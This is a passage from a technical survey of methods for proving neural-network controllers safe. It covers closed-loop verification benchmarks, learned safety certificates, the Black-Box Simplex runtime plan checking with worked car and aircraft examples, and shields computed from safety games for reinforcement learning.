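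### Why correct advisories don't keep aircraft apart

Proofs about single outputs are much easier, and the oldest benchmark for them is the set of networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes how each network takes five measurements of its own aircraft and another nearby, such as their distance, angles and speeds, and outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The software's designers wrote properties for the networks to satisfy. Property 3 requires that the network not output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards its own.

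A verification tool can prove this for every combination of measurements in the specified range. But a network that always advises a weak turn towards the intruder would satisfy Property 3, because it never outputs "clear of conflict", even though it would steer the aircraft into a collision.

More properties of the same kind would exclude this network. They still wouldn't prove separation, because the distance between the aircraft depends on the whole series of advisories, how quickly the aircraft turns after each one, and what the intruder does meanwhile. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the proof for a complete system into three lemmas. The first proves a property of the network. The second shows that the property still holds in physical terms once other software has converted measurements into the network's inputs and its outputs into actions. The third shows that this physical property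 is enough for the complete system to meet its requirement. Proving Property 3 provides only a lemma of the first kind.

### How far the tools reach

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for neural controllers. Akinwande and colleagues reran its 2025 problems after converting the plants to discrete time, so their results are not the competition's scores. The table compares CLIPPER with CORA, the strongest of the five older tools they tested, on the eight problems whose requirements hold.

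| Plant | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Horizon | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 steps, 5 s | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart with a rotating actuator | 4 | 3 × 100 | 20 steps, 20 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 steps, 3 s | 3.5 s | inconclusive |
| Car steering to a target | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 steps, 10 s | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
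| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 steps, 6 s | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 steps, 6 s | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 steps, 40 s | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 steps, 5 s | inconclusive | inconclusive |

None of the six tools proved the last two systems, the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft. One obstacle is dimension, as the quadrotor has twelve state variables. The docking spacecraft has only four, and its dynamics are linear, but its starting positions cover a square 36 units wide, compared with 0.05 units for the car steering to a target.

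The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but verifying the one trained to resist small changes in its inputs took an eighth as long with CLIPPER and less than a thirtieth as long with CORA. Training can therefore affect verification time as much as network size does, which is encouraging for this view because engineers control the training.

The proofs' short time horizons are a more serious limitation. The cruise-control proof covers five seconds of driving after the car in front brakes. A longer trip needs either a proof that the plant ends each period inside the set of starting states that the proof assumed, as in the two-neuron example, or a fallback that can take over from wherever the plant ends. The proofs also use the discrete-time model, so they don't rule out violations between steps.

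Tools that check a network by itself are tested on much larger networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a contest between 13 tools with 3,618 problems. The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while the largest controller in the table that any tool verified, the one for the cart, has about 21,000. But in the classifier problems, the tools check only whether changes to the pixels of one image can change its label. The ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each, account for 186 of the problems. The competition also includes networks that serve as certificates for control systems, and these have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs.

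Controllers that rely on cameras or sonar also need a proof about perception. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its developers verified some aspects of the closed loop and the networks that interpret the sonar images, and added simulation and runtime monitoring.

All these results depend on the verification tool being correct. The organisers of VNN-COMP can run a network on a claimed counterexample to see whether it is real, but they have no similarly simple way to check a claim that a property holds. They award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. An AI coding assistant did most of the work on the second-placed tool over two months. A tool that does well in a competition may still contain a bug that affects someone's controller. Cordeiro and colleagues discuss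 one remedy, in which the tool outputs a proof that a small, separately verified program can check.

They also warn that many verification tools model the network in exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Researchers have found inputs for which the floating-point network violates properties proved for the real-valued version.

### Proofs without a time limit

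Prebet and colleagues avoid the bounded horizon by proving something about the plant first and the network second. They use KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. They explain the method with a simplified car at position p, whose controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. The car must keep p above zero. They describe the permitted commands with one condition,

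p + Tv > 0,

and prove by induction that any controller that respects it keeps the car safe forever. If p is 2 m and T is 0.5 seconds, for instance, any velocity above −4 m/s is allowed.

The remaining task is to prove that for every positive p, the network outputs a v that satisfies the condition. This is a proof about single outputs, like the one for Property 3. But the condition, unlike Property 3, comes from a closed-loop proof, so a network that meets it can't cause a violation later.

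Prebet and colleagues prove that any controller obeying the conditions they derive will avoid collisions on a motorway trip of any length, even when reaction times and braking power vary within limits. Their model has one lane and one other car, either ahead or behind. The two neural controllers they trained in the case study's simulator violated these conditions, and the analysis characterised all of the controllers' unsafe behaviours. Prebet and colleagues also found that the simulator didn't match the written specification, so a network trained in it could learn behaviour that the specification forbids.

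The conditions from the failed verification can still be used at runtime, either as a monitor that calls a fallback or as a filter that selects the network's most probable permitted action. So engineers can try to verify the network and still have an enforcer if the proof fails.

### Certificates checked after training

Motorway driving is regular enough for people to write down an invariant. When they can't write one down, they can train a second network to represent it and then verify it. Clement and colleagues do this with a neural Hamilton-Jacobi certificate. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns each state a value V that measures the worst constraint violation along the trajectory from that state, so states with V ≤ 0 are safe. Computing V exactly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, and a network can only approximate it.

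The fallback is fixed throughout. Let h(x) ≤ 0 mean that state x satisfies the constraints, and let f(x) be the next state under the fallback. A verification tool checks two conditions for every state:

- If V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
- If V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

These are the two properties of the recoverable region in the classical induction proof. If they hold, it doesn't matter that V was learned.

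During training, the program searches for states that break either condition and adjusts V to correct them. When it stops finding any, an exact solver checks the whole state space and either certifies V or returns another counterexample. Clement and colleagues improved the search by looking for entire regions of violations instead of single points. On a robot arm with six state variables, this raised the certificate's coverage from 49% to 70% of the states from which the fallback was safe in simulation, and cut the average total time from 7,955 to 1,732 seconds. The final check took about 70 seconds, compared with 2.6 for a pendulum with two variables. On a cart balancing a pole, the certificate covered only 45% of such states, so an enforcer using it would reject many safe commands.

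The certificate networks have just two hidden layers of 32 neurons. A more important limitation is that the solver works with f̂, a neural approximation of the plant f that the program learned from data. The safety theorem assumes that f̂ equals f everywhere in the certified region. If it doesn't, the proof may not hold for the real plant.

Clement and colleagues suggest adding a margin. Suppose that f̂ is never wrong by more than ε and that V changes by at most L times any change in the state. If the solver proves that V(f̂(x)) ≤ −Lε wherever V(x) ≤ 0, then

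V(f(x)) ≤ V(f̂(x)) + Lε ≤ 0,

and the certificate holds for f as well. With L = 3 and ε = 0.02, the solver has to prove that the next value is at most −0.06. This is harder, because the fallback now has to push the plant inwards from the edge of the region, so the region will usually shrink. Engineers also need a value of ε that holds at every state in the region. A small average error on test data doesn't provide one. (CLIPPER doesn't have this problem with its own approximations, because its linear bounds always enclose the plant equations. The equations can still be wrong about the real machine.)

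The racing car shows how easily people can give a certificate too much credit. The fallback alone crashed in four of the five simulated runs, even though it was the certified controller. The certificate covers only some states, and its model assumes that the free space on either side of the car stays constant. The enforcer had no crashes in its five runs, but it also braked whenever the car was about to leave the certified region or exceeded its operating limits. The certificate doesn't cover that braking, so the runs are evidence only for the two together.

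Engineers can also train the enforcer. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard optimisation-based filter with linear inequalities. Engineers normally derive these inequalities from a model of the plant, but Yin and colleagues learn them by trial and error, without a model. They keep the rest of the filter's structure so that they can analyse the filter afterwards.

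Their certificate applies to a linear plant, xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, and a safe set with flat sides. It is based on the worst case, which is the state in the set and the desired command for which the filter's output takes the plant furthest outside. Finding the worst case exactly is hard, so they propose solving a relaxed problem that can only overestimate it. If the overestimate stays inside the set, the filter is safe for every desired command.

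This certificate requires the matrices A and B, so the proof needs the model that training avoided. It also assumes that the filter solves its optimisation problem exactly, but the trained version stops after a fixed number of steps, typically ten. It does not cover states where the inequalities have no solution.

In simulations of a cart balancing a pole under heavy noise, the filter never violated the constraints in 100 runs, while an ordinary network trained for the same job violated them in 9.6% of time steps. This is a good test result, but the theorem doesn't apply directly because the simulated cart was nonlinear.

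### What happens when the network changes

A proof about a network applies only to the weights that were verified, so if engineers retrain the network, even slightly, they have to verify it again. Clement and colleagues' training program, for example, calls the solver again after changing a certificate that failed.

For a controller that learns in service, verification time would add up. Phan and colleagues' rover received about 71,000 retraining updates. At 2.6 seconds per check, the shortest average time for the certificates above, verifying the network after every update would take more than two days. A full closed-loop proof could take far longer. Engineers could instead collect the updates, verify the result once, and leave the old network in control until the new one passes. This is practical for a manufacturer that releases a new version every few months. But a controller that changes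 while it drives would always be running on unverified weights, so its safety has to come from a proved fallback or from runtime checks.

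## The case for checking each plan when it is made

A runtime check only has to cover the plant's current state, which is far easier than proving something about every state a controller might meet. Supporters of the third view argue that such checks are enough. In their designs, the controller produces a short plan in every control period, and the decision module predicts where that plan would take the plant. The module stores the latest plan that passed the check, and the plant carries out that plan if the next one fails.

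Checking each plan when it is made lets engineers use fallbacks that nobody knows how to verify in advance. Model predictive control, for example, plans a few seconds ahead by solving an optimisation problem in every control period. It often works well, but it is hard to prove beforehand that it will avoid an obstacle, because that depends on what the solver finds in the time available. Mehmood and colleagues designed Black-Box Simplex so that the fallback could be a controller of this kind or a neural network.

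### One control period in Black-Box Simplex

The architecture has the same three components as classical Simplex, but the learned controller passes its command to the fallback instead of the decision module. Each period has four steps:

1. The learned controller receives the state and proposes one command.
2. The unverified fallback extends that command to a plan, a finite sequence of commands that starts with the proposed one and then tries to bring the plant to safety.
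3. The decision module checks the plan. If the plan is permanently safe, the module stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise, it discards the new plan and keeps the old one.
4. The module sends the first command of the stored plan to the plant and deletes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the module keeps it and sends it again in every later period.

A plan is permanently safe if the plant satisfies its constraints throughout the plan and keeps satisfying them when the last command repeats forever. This must hold for every disturbance the plant model allows. For a car, braking to a standstill and then holding the brake is permanently safe if the road ahead is long enough.

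The car from the earlier example travels at 20 m/s, brakes at 8 m/s² and has a control period of 0.1 seconds. Suppose the obstacle is 29.5 m away and the learned controller always proposes holding the current speed. The plan is to hold that speed for one control period, then use the fallback, which brakes fully. The car travels 2 m in the first period and 25 m while braking, for a total of 27 m.

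- **Period 1.** The obstacle is 29.5 m away, so the plan fits. The module stores it and tells the car to hold its speed. The stored plan now consists of braking.
- **Period 2.** The obstacle is 27.5 m away. A new plan still fits, with half a metre to spare, and the car holds its speed again.
- **Period 3.** The obstacle is 25.5 m away, and a new plan would need 27 m. The module rejects it and starts the stored braking plan, which stops the car half a metre before the obstacle.

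The module didn't use a formula for the recoverable region or rely on the fallback being correct. If a bug had caused the fallback to plan an acceleration in period 2, the module would have predicted the crash, rejected that plan and carried out the braking plan stored in period 1.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The safety theorem has two premises. The plant must start with a permanently safe plan in storage, and the decision module must be correct, which means that it accepts only permanently safe plans. The plant then never violates its constraints, whatever the learned controller and the fallback produce. The proof is an induction like the classical one, except that it carries a plan from one period to the next instead of a region:

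1. The initial plan is permanently safe from the initial state.
2. Suppose that the stored plan is permanently safe at the start of some period. The module either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe plan.
3. The module sends the first command. The rest of the plan is permanently safe from the next state, because the check on the whole plan covered everything that happens after that command.
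4. Every command therefore comes from a permanently safe plan, so every state satisfies the constraints.

A module that rejects every new plan is also correct by this definition. It would make the plant follow its initial plan forever, which is safe and useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, on transparency. The learned controller's command reaches the plant in every period if three conditions hold:

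- After each of the learned controller's commands, some permanently safe plan still exists.
- The fallback finds a permanently safe plan that starts with the proposed command whenever there is one.
- The decision module accepts every permanently safe plan.

These conditions are much stronger than those for safety. The safety theorem requires only that the module never accept an unsafe plan. The transparency theorem also requires that the module never reject a safe plan and that the fallback find a safe plan whenever one exists. Neither solvers for nonlinear planning problems nor checkers that compute reachable sets offer such a guarantee. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that the overestimate in reachable sets can build up along a plan, which makes long safe plans the most likely to be wrongly rejected.

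It is possible to guarantee something weaker. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, describe a filter that draws N random plans for what could follow the proposed command. It passes the command if at least one of them is safe and otherwise uses a stored plan. Suppose that

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1).

Then, with confidence 1 − β, an intervention means that the chance of drawing a safe plan was at most ε. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the filter must draw 757 plans. The guarantee applies only to the distribution the filter draws from, so a filter that samples in the wrong places can miss an easy escape and still satisfy the theorem. In one simulation, a robot got stuck among obstacles when its filter concentrated its samples around a single manoeuvre, but reached its goal when the filter kept several alternatives open.

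Park and colleagues also tested the filter on 100 simulated road crossings with five vehicles and a learned controller. Fifteen crossings ended in collisions without the filter and none did with it, but the filter intervened in 38.

### Simulated aircraft and robots

The Black-Box Simplex experiments from 2021–22 were all simulations. In the larger study, F-16s start evenly spaced around a circle and fly towards the opposite side, so they would all meet in the middle. An ordinary autopilot stands in for the learned controller, and the ACAS Xu networks from the previous section are the fallback.

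There are good reasons not to trust these networks here. They are a lossy compression of a table of hundreds of gigabytes, and engineers have mostly analysed the system with two aircraft, not fifteen. The advisories are also meant to produce turns of 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, but an F-16 has to roll before its heading changes.

Mehmood and colleagues compared the networks acting alone with the same networks behind a decision module that required 1,500 ft of horizontal separation. The table gives the smallest distance between any two aircraft.

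| Aircraft | Networks alone | With checked plans |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks violated even the 500 ft limit that defines a near mid-air collision. With four, they kept the aircraft safe but sent them on wide detours. The checked version let the aircraft pass much closer together and stay nearer to their direct routes, so its smaller separation is the better result. In a test with seven aircraft, the module maintained each of three required distances (1,500, 1,000 and 500 ft) without changing the networks. Changing the distance in the original system would have required recomputing the table and retraining the networks.

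The result for fifteen aircraft is impressive because the plant has 240 state variables, far more than in any of the closed-loop proofs in the previous section. The aircraft settled into something like a roundabout that nobody had programmed. But the half-foot margin shows that the module allows everything its model permits. A real aircraft that differed slightly from the model could have broken the limit, though it would still have been well outside the 500 ft zone.

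In the other study, robots cross a circle with a radius of 10 units and must stay at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers use model predictive control, and the experimenters made them unreliable by cutting the solver's iterations short. In a run with twelve robots, the module rejected ten plans. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

That run was unusually successful. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues repeated each experiment 20 times, and with twelve robots, only 8% reached their targets on average. The fallback drives the robots out of the circle. When two robots were in danger, the module switched all twelve to the stored plan, handed control back, then switched again a few steps later. The robots stayed safe, but this cycle could repeat indefinitely and keep them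 from reaching their targets.

The remedy was to switch only some of the robots to the stored plan. If a plan fails the check, the module replaces one robot's part of it with that robot's part of the stored plan and checks the mixture. It continues robot by robot until a mixture passes. In the worst case, it uses the complete stored plan, which is already known to be safe. This raised the success rate from 8% to 99% with twelve robots and from zero to 59% with sixteen. However, the module may have to run its check many times in one period.

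### How a finite plan becomes safe forever

A prediction covers a limited time, so the checker also has to examine where the plan ends. A collision-free plan can still end in a state where a collision has become unavoidable. Designers prevent this with a terminal condition, which requires the last state to lie in a set where the plant can safely remain.

The plan can then be extended as the plant carries it out. Park and colleagues delete the command that the filter has just sent and append one that keeps the plant in the terminal set, so the plan stays the same length and is still safe. If the terminal set consists of stopped states, the plan has to last longer than the plant takes to stop. Their robot can stop from full speed in ten steps, and its plans are twenty steps long.

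Aircraft can't stop, so they need a different argument, as do robots that keep moving. The robots in the crossing experiment end each plan with zero acceleration, so they continue in straight lines. The checker requires that the lines ahead of any two robots do not cross, and Mehmood and colleagues conclude that the robots will never collide. As stated, the requirement is not quite enough to guarantee this. If two robots travel the same way on parallel tracks one unit apart, with the faster one behind, their paths never cross, but the faster robot will pass the other at a distance of one unit, which is below the limit of 1.7.

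A slightly different test closes the gap. Let r be the position of one robot relative to another at the end of the plan, and w its relative velocity. After a further time t, the square of their distance is

|r|² + 2t(r·w) + t²|w|².

If r·w is zero or positive, the distance afterwards never falls below its value at the end of the plan. The test for the F-16s works this way, requiring that for several seconds every aircraft has been rolled by less than 15 degrees and every pair has been moving apart. If they all then fly straight and level, they keep moving apart.

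Disturbances make permanent safety much harder to prove when the plan ends in a fixed command. In one test, Mehmood and colleagues allowed a disturbance to change each component of a robot's velocity by up to 0.02 in every step. The computed sets of reachable positions stayed manageable over a short plan. But a robot that then holds zero acceleration does nothing to correct its drift. After 100 steps, or 30 seconds, the disturbances could have changed its velocity by 2, its top speed. No test on the plan's final state can guarantee that holding zero acceleration will stay safe forever. The end of the plan needs a controller that reacts to the state. Mehmood and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, steering the plant to a region where a simple stabilising controller provably works.

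### Four related methods

Several other enforcers rely on a plan that ends in a terminal set. Wang and colleagues call them implicit safety certificates because nobody writes down the set of safe states. Instead, a state counts as safe if the program can find a safe plan from it.

A predictive safety filter optimises the whole plan. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the standard form. The filter looks for commands u₀, u₁, … that minimise

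‖u₀ − u_des‖²,

where u_des is the learned controller's command. The plan must follow the plant model, satisfy the constraints at every step and end in the terminal set. If some safe plan starts with the desired command, the filter passes that command on unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change that allows a safe plan. The terminal set can be small, such as the neighbourhood of a resting point where a simple linear controller works, because planning ahead greatly extends the region from which the plant can reach it.

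The other three methods start from a backup policy, a known rule for bringing the plant to the terminal set and keeping it there. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods in a common notation.

- **Model predictive shielding** simulates the learned controller for one control period and the backup policy after that. If the simulated plant stays safe and ends in the terminal set, the learned controller acts for that period. If not, the backup policy takes over. The takeover is safe because the previous period's simulation included it.
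- **gatekeeper** runs the same test with different switching times. It looks for the longest time that the learned controller could stay in charge before a safe switch to the backup policy. It lets the learned controller act if it finds any such time greater than zero.
- **Backup control barrier functions** simulate the backup policy from the current state and measure the safety margin h at points along the way. The filter then finds the command closest to the desired one for which every margin satisfies dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A margin can therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but it can't shrink at all once it reaches zero. The plant receives the optimised command and never has to carry out the backup manoeuvre itself.

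The difference between shielding and gatekeeper matters when a system temporarily cannot retreat to safety. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a corridor with a moving obstacle as wide as the corridor and twice as fast as the robot. The robot is safe in a side pocket or at the goal. Partway along, it may no longer have time to return to the pocket but still be able to reach the goal. Model predictive shielding checks only whether the robot can retreat immediately, so it never lets the robot go that far, while gatekeeper can find a plan that continues to the goal.

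In five trials from random starting points, a conventional controller filled the role of the learned one. Gatekeeper let it run undisturbed for 87.5% of the steps, and the robot reached its goal. The figure was 55.3% for shielding and 28.8% for backup barrier functions, and with both methods the robot kept retreating to the pocket. On a simulated motorway, all three methods completed the trip, but only gatekeeper never intervened.

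The group that developed gatekeeper made this comparison, and the corridor suits its method well. But Kim and colleagues also prove that, in general, gatekeeper accepts every state that shielding accepts, as long as its search includes a switch after one period. They prove the same for backup barrier functions, except for states on the edge of the region where those filters are inactive.

The longer search has a drawback that the theorem doesn't show. In the corridor, gatekeeper simulates up to ten seconds of the main controller and twelve of the backup policy, so it requires the obstacle's position up to 22 seconds ahead. It also needs a copy of the main controller to run in the simulation. That is easy for the simple controller in this test, but for a network that steers by camera, the simulation would have to generate the camera's future images. Black-Box Simplex avoids this problem because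 it needs only the learned controller's next command.

### What engineers still have to prove in advance

Black-Box Simplex removes the need for a proof that the fallback works from every state in which it may take over. Like classical Simplex, it still needs a correct decision module and a sound plant model. It also needs two things that are specific to checking plans:

- **An initial safe plan.** The F-16s start with a plan to fly in clockwise circles forever, and the robots start at rest with a plan to stay there. Sheikhi and colleagues point out that this is much easier than supplying a classical fallback, because the plan has to work from only one state.
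- **A valid terminal condition.** Somebody has to prove that a plant which ends a plan in the terminal set can stay safe from then on.

The terminal condition still requires a small version of the classical proof. A backup policy, as Kim and colleagues define it, must keep the plant inside the terminal set after the plant enters it, which is a closed-loop property of a controller. In Black-Box Simplex, the command that repeats at the end of the plan serves the same purpose. The proof takes one line for a robot that can stop and some geometry for a formation of aircraft. It may be as hard as verifying a fallback controller if the plant has no simple resting state.

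Building a correct checker is also less simple than it sounds. For a deterministic plant, the module can simulate the plan, but the simulation has to cover the time between steps, as Wang and colleagues warn. Consider two of the crossing robots at their top speed of 2 units per second, moving in opposite directions. They travel 1.2 units relative to each other in a 0.3-second step. A checker could find them exactly 1.7 units apart at the start and end of that step, although halfway through they were only

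√(1.7² − 0.6²) ≈ 1.59

units apart. Engineers can solve this by checking against a slightly larger distance. The F-16 simulations raise a similar issue, because they use a standard numerical method that approximates the aircraft's path without giving a guaranteed bound on the error.

### When the checker answers late

The obvious objection to all these methods is that they do their hardest computing while the plant is moving, when a check may have to finish in a tenth of a second. A proof done before deployment can run for a week.

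For some plants, one control period is more than enough time to check a plan. On a laptop, checking a plan for seven robots took about 1.5 ms with uncertain sensors and about 2 ms with disturbances, out of a control period of 300 ms. In the corridor, gatekeeper took 10.9 ms to test many switching times one after another and 1.3 ms to test them in parallel, which is about as long as shielding took.

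Checking plans in time is harder for the F-16s. The program simulates one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If one processor simulates fifteen in turn, the speed falls to about 3.7 times real time, so it can simulate only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. The aircraft need almost two minutes to cross the circle. A real formation would probably need faster code or several processors. Computation can also limit predictive safety filters. With a linear plant and flat-sided constraints, solvers reliably handle the standard optimisation problem that results, but with a nonlinear plant the solver may not find a good plan in time, or any plan.

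Mehmood and colleagues answer that a late check can't make the plant unsafe. If no answer arrives within a set time limit, the module treats the plan as rejected and the plant follows the stored plan. In the car example, if the check in period 2 is late, the module sends the next stored command, which is to brake. The car slows by 0.8 m/s to 19.2 m/s, with 25.54 m to go. In period 3, the check finishes on time. Holding the new speed for one period and then braking would take 24.96 m, so the module accepts that plan and returns control. The same time limit protects against a learned controller or fallback that gets stuck in a loop and produces nothing.

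If answers keep arriving late, the plant completes its stored plan, so the car stops or the aircraft leave their routes. Sheikhi and colleagues accept that the architecture is "not well suited" to systems where this happens often. In their view, it replaces the hard problem of proving safety with the easier one of making a program fast enough.

This reply is sound only if the timer and the part of the module that sends stored commands are never late, so both must be protected from the heavy computation running alongside them. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware.

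The plan also has to start from the right state. The theorem assumes that the proposal, the check and the command happen at the same instant. An F-16 in the simulations flies at 807 feet per second, so it covers 1,614 feet in the two seconds between decisions, which is more than the required separation. If the module took the full two seconds to approve a plan, every aircraft would be more than 1,500 feet from where the plan assumed it was. Engineers can correct for this by predicting the state the plant will reach under the stored plan by the deadline, and having the controllers plan from that state.

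## The case for computing the permitted actions from a model

A plan check covers one plan from one state. If the plant has few enough states, a program can do the equivalent work for every state and every action before the plant runs, as supporters of the fourth view propose. They write a model of the plant and its surroundings, and a formal specification of what must never happen. From these, a program computes which actions in each state still leave a way to keep the plant safe. The resulting shield lets the learned controller choose freely among those actions. This method requires no proof about the learned controller, and nobody has to supply a fallback.

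Most research on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The agent has to try actions before it has learned what they do, so the plant needs protection during training too. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), building on an earlier idea for shielding ordinary software and hardware.

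### The safety game

The program treats safety as a game between the controller and the environment. In each turn, the controller picks an action, and the environment then picks one of the outcomes that the model allows. The controller loses if the plant enters a forbidden state. The environment stands for everything uncertain, such as wind, other vehicles or a slippery floor. Treating these as an opponent covers the worst case, so a controller that can always win is safe against anything the model allows.

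The states from which the controller can keep the plant safe forever are called the winning region. To find it, the program starts with every state that isn't forbidden and repeats two steps:

1. Cross out every action that could take the plant outside the current set, for any choice the environment might make.
2. Remove every state that has no actions left.

The procedure stops when a round removes no more states. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes an efficient way to do this. The program keeps a list of removed states and works backwards from each one to the actions that could lead there. It must eventually stop, because it can cross out each action in each state only once. According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), the computation needed to build and solve a game is proportional to its number of states.

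The set that remains, called the winning region, is a fixpoint. Every state in it has at least one action that keeps the plant in the set, whatever the environment does. The classical induction proof therefore still works with the winning region in place of the recoverable region. The winning region is usually larger because it doesn't depend on one particular fallback.

Solving the game also produces a fallback, since a controller that always takes some permitted action is safe. Shielding therefore still involves a verified controller, but engineers don't have to design it, because the program constructs it and proves it safe in the same computation.

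### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot is d cells from a wall and moves towards it at a speed v of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. In each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and then it moves at the new speed. It may touch the wall, at d = 0, but must not go any further. If d is at most 10, there are 44 states.

The table shows the smallest distance that the program still accepts at each speed after each round.

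| Speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In round 1, the program removes the states from which the robot hits the wall in the next step even if it brakes. At speed 2, braking still moves the robot one cell, so the program removes distance 0. At speed 3, braking moves it two cells, so the program removes distances 0 and 1. In round 2, the program removes distance 2 at speed 3, because braking there would take the robot to distance 0 at speed 2, which the program removed in round 1. Round 3 removes nothing, so 40 of the 44 states remain.

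The general formula for the fixpoint is

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2,

because a robot that brakes in every step moves (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 cells before it stops.

At distance 4 and speed 2, the shield compares three actions:

- **Brake.** The robot moves to distance 3 at speed 1. It needs a distance of 0, so the shield permits this.
- **Hold speed.** The robot moves to distance 2 at speed 2. It needs a distance of 1, so the shield permits this too.
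- **Accelerate.** The robot moves to distance 1 at speed 3. It needs a distance of 3, so the shield forbids this.

Accelerating would not cause a crash in this step, but in the next step the robot would move at least two cells with only one left.

So far, the robot's actions alone have determined what happens. Suppose instead that the floor is slippery, and a moving robot may slide one extra cell in any step. The robot may then need 2 cells to stop from speed 2 and 5 cells from speed 3. At distance 4 and speed 2, holding speed could leave it at distance 1, which is one cell short. The shield now permits only braking because the model includes the possibility of a slide, even though the robot might not slide.

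### Rules about time

A specification can also restrict sequences of actions. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a tank that holds 100 litres of hot water. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds.

They write these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. One rule is that, at all times, if the valve is open now and closed in the next second, it stays closed for the two seconds after that. A program translates the rules into an automaton that tracks how recently the valve changed. Combining the automaton with the model of the tank gives a game with 602 states.

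The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres while the valve is closed. Neither threshold appears in the specification; the program computed both in less than a second.

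### Masking actions and replacing them

A masking shield (a "pre-shield" in the literature) gives the learned controller a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A replacing shield (a "post-shield") lets the controller choose first and substitutes a permitted action if the choice is forbidden.

Both kinds of shield prevent forbidden actions from reaching the plant during training, however badly the agent behaves. A masking shield needs a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of permitted actions. A replacing shield works with any controller, including one that has finished training, but the designer must decide what the agent should learn when the shield overrides it.

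Alshiekh and colleagues consider two answers. The agent can receive a penalty for the action it proposed, or it can credit that action with the reward that the replacement earned. Penalties teach the agent to avoid forbidden actions, as in Neural Simplex, whereas the second method gives it no reason to avoid them. But penalties don't guarantee that the finished controller will never propose a forbidden action, so the replacing shield has to stay on after training under either method.

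A masking shield also has to stay on, because the agent has never tried the forbidden actions and so has learned nothing about their consequences. Könighofer and colleagues write that safety is guaranteed "as long as the shield is used", so a controller used without its shield needs its own safety proof.

Shields need not slow down learning. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' simulations, a car learning to drive around a block learned faster with a shield and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing and left learning performance unchanged. An agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first permitted one. The agent can then learn about several actions from a single step, which helped it find better routes in a grid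 world.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove a strong form of transparency. The shield forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, that action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. But a crude model includes outcomes that can't really happen, and the shield will forbid harmless actions because of them.

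### Permitting a small risk

In many environments, every useful action carries some risk, so a shield that requires absolute safety would forbid almost everything. A probabilistic shield uses a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state after each action.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

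risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′).

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, P is the probability of reaching each one, and r(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any controller could achieve from there. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most a chosen threshold. (If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones.)

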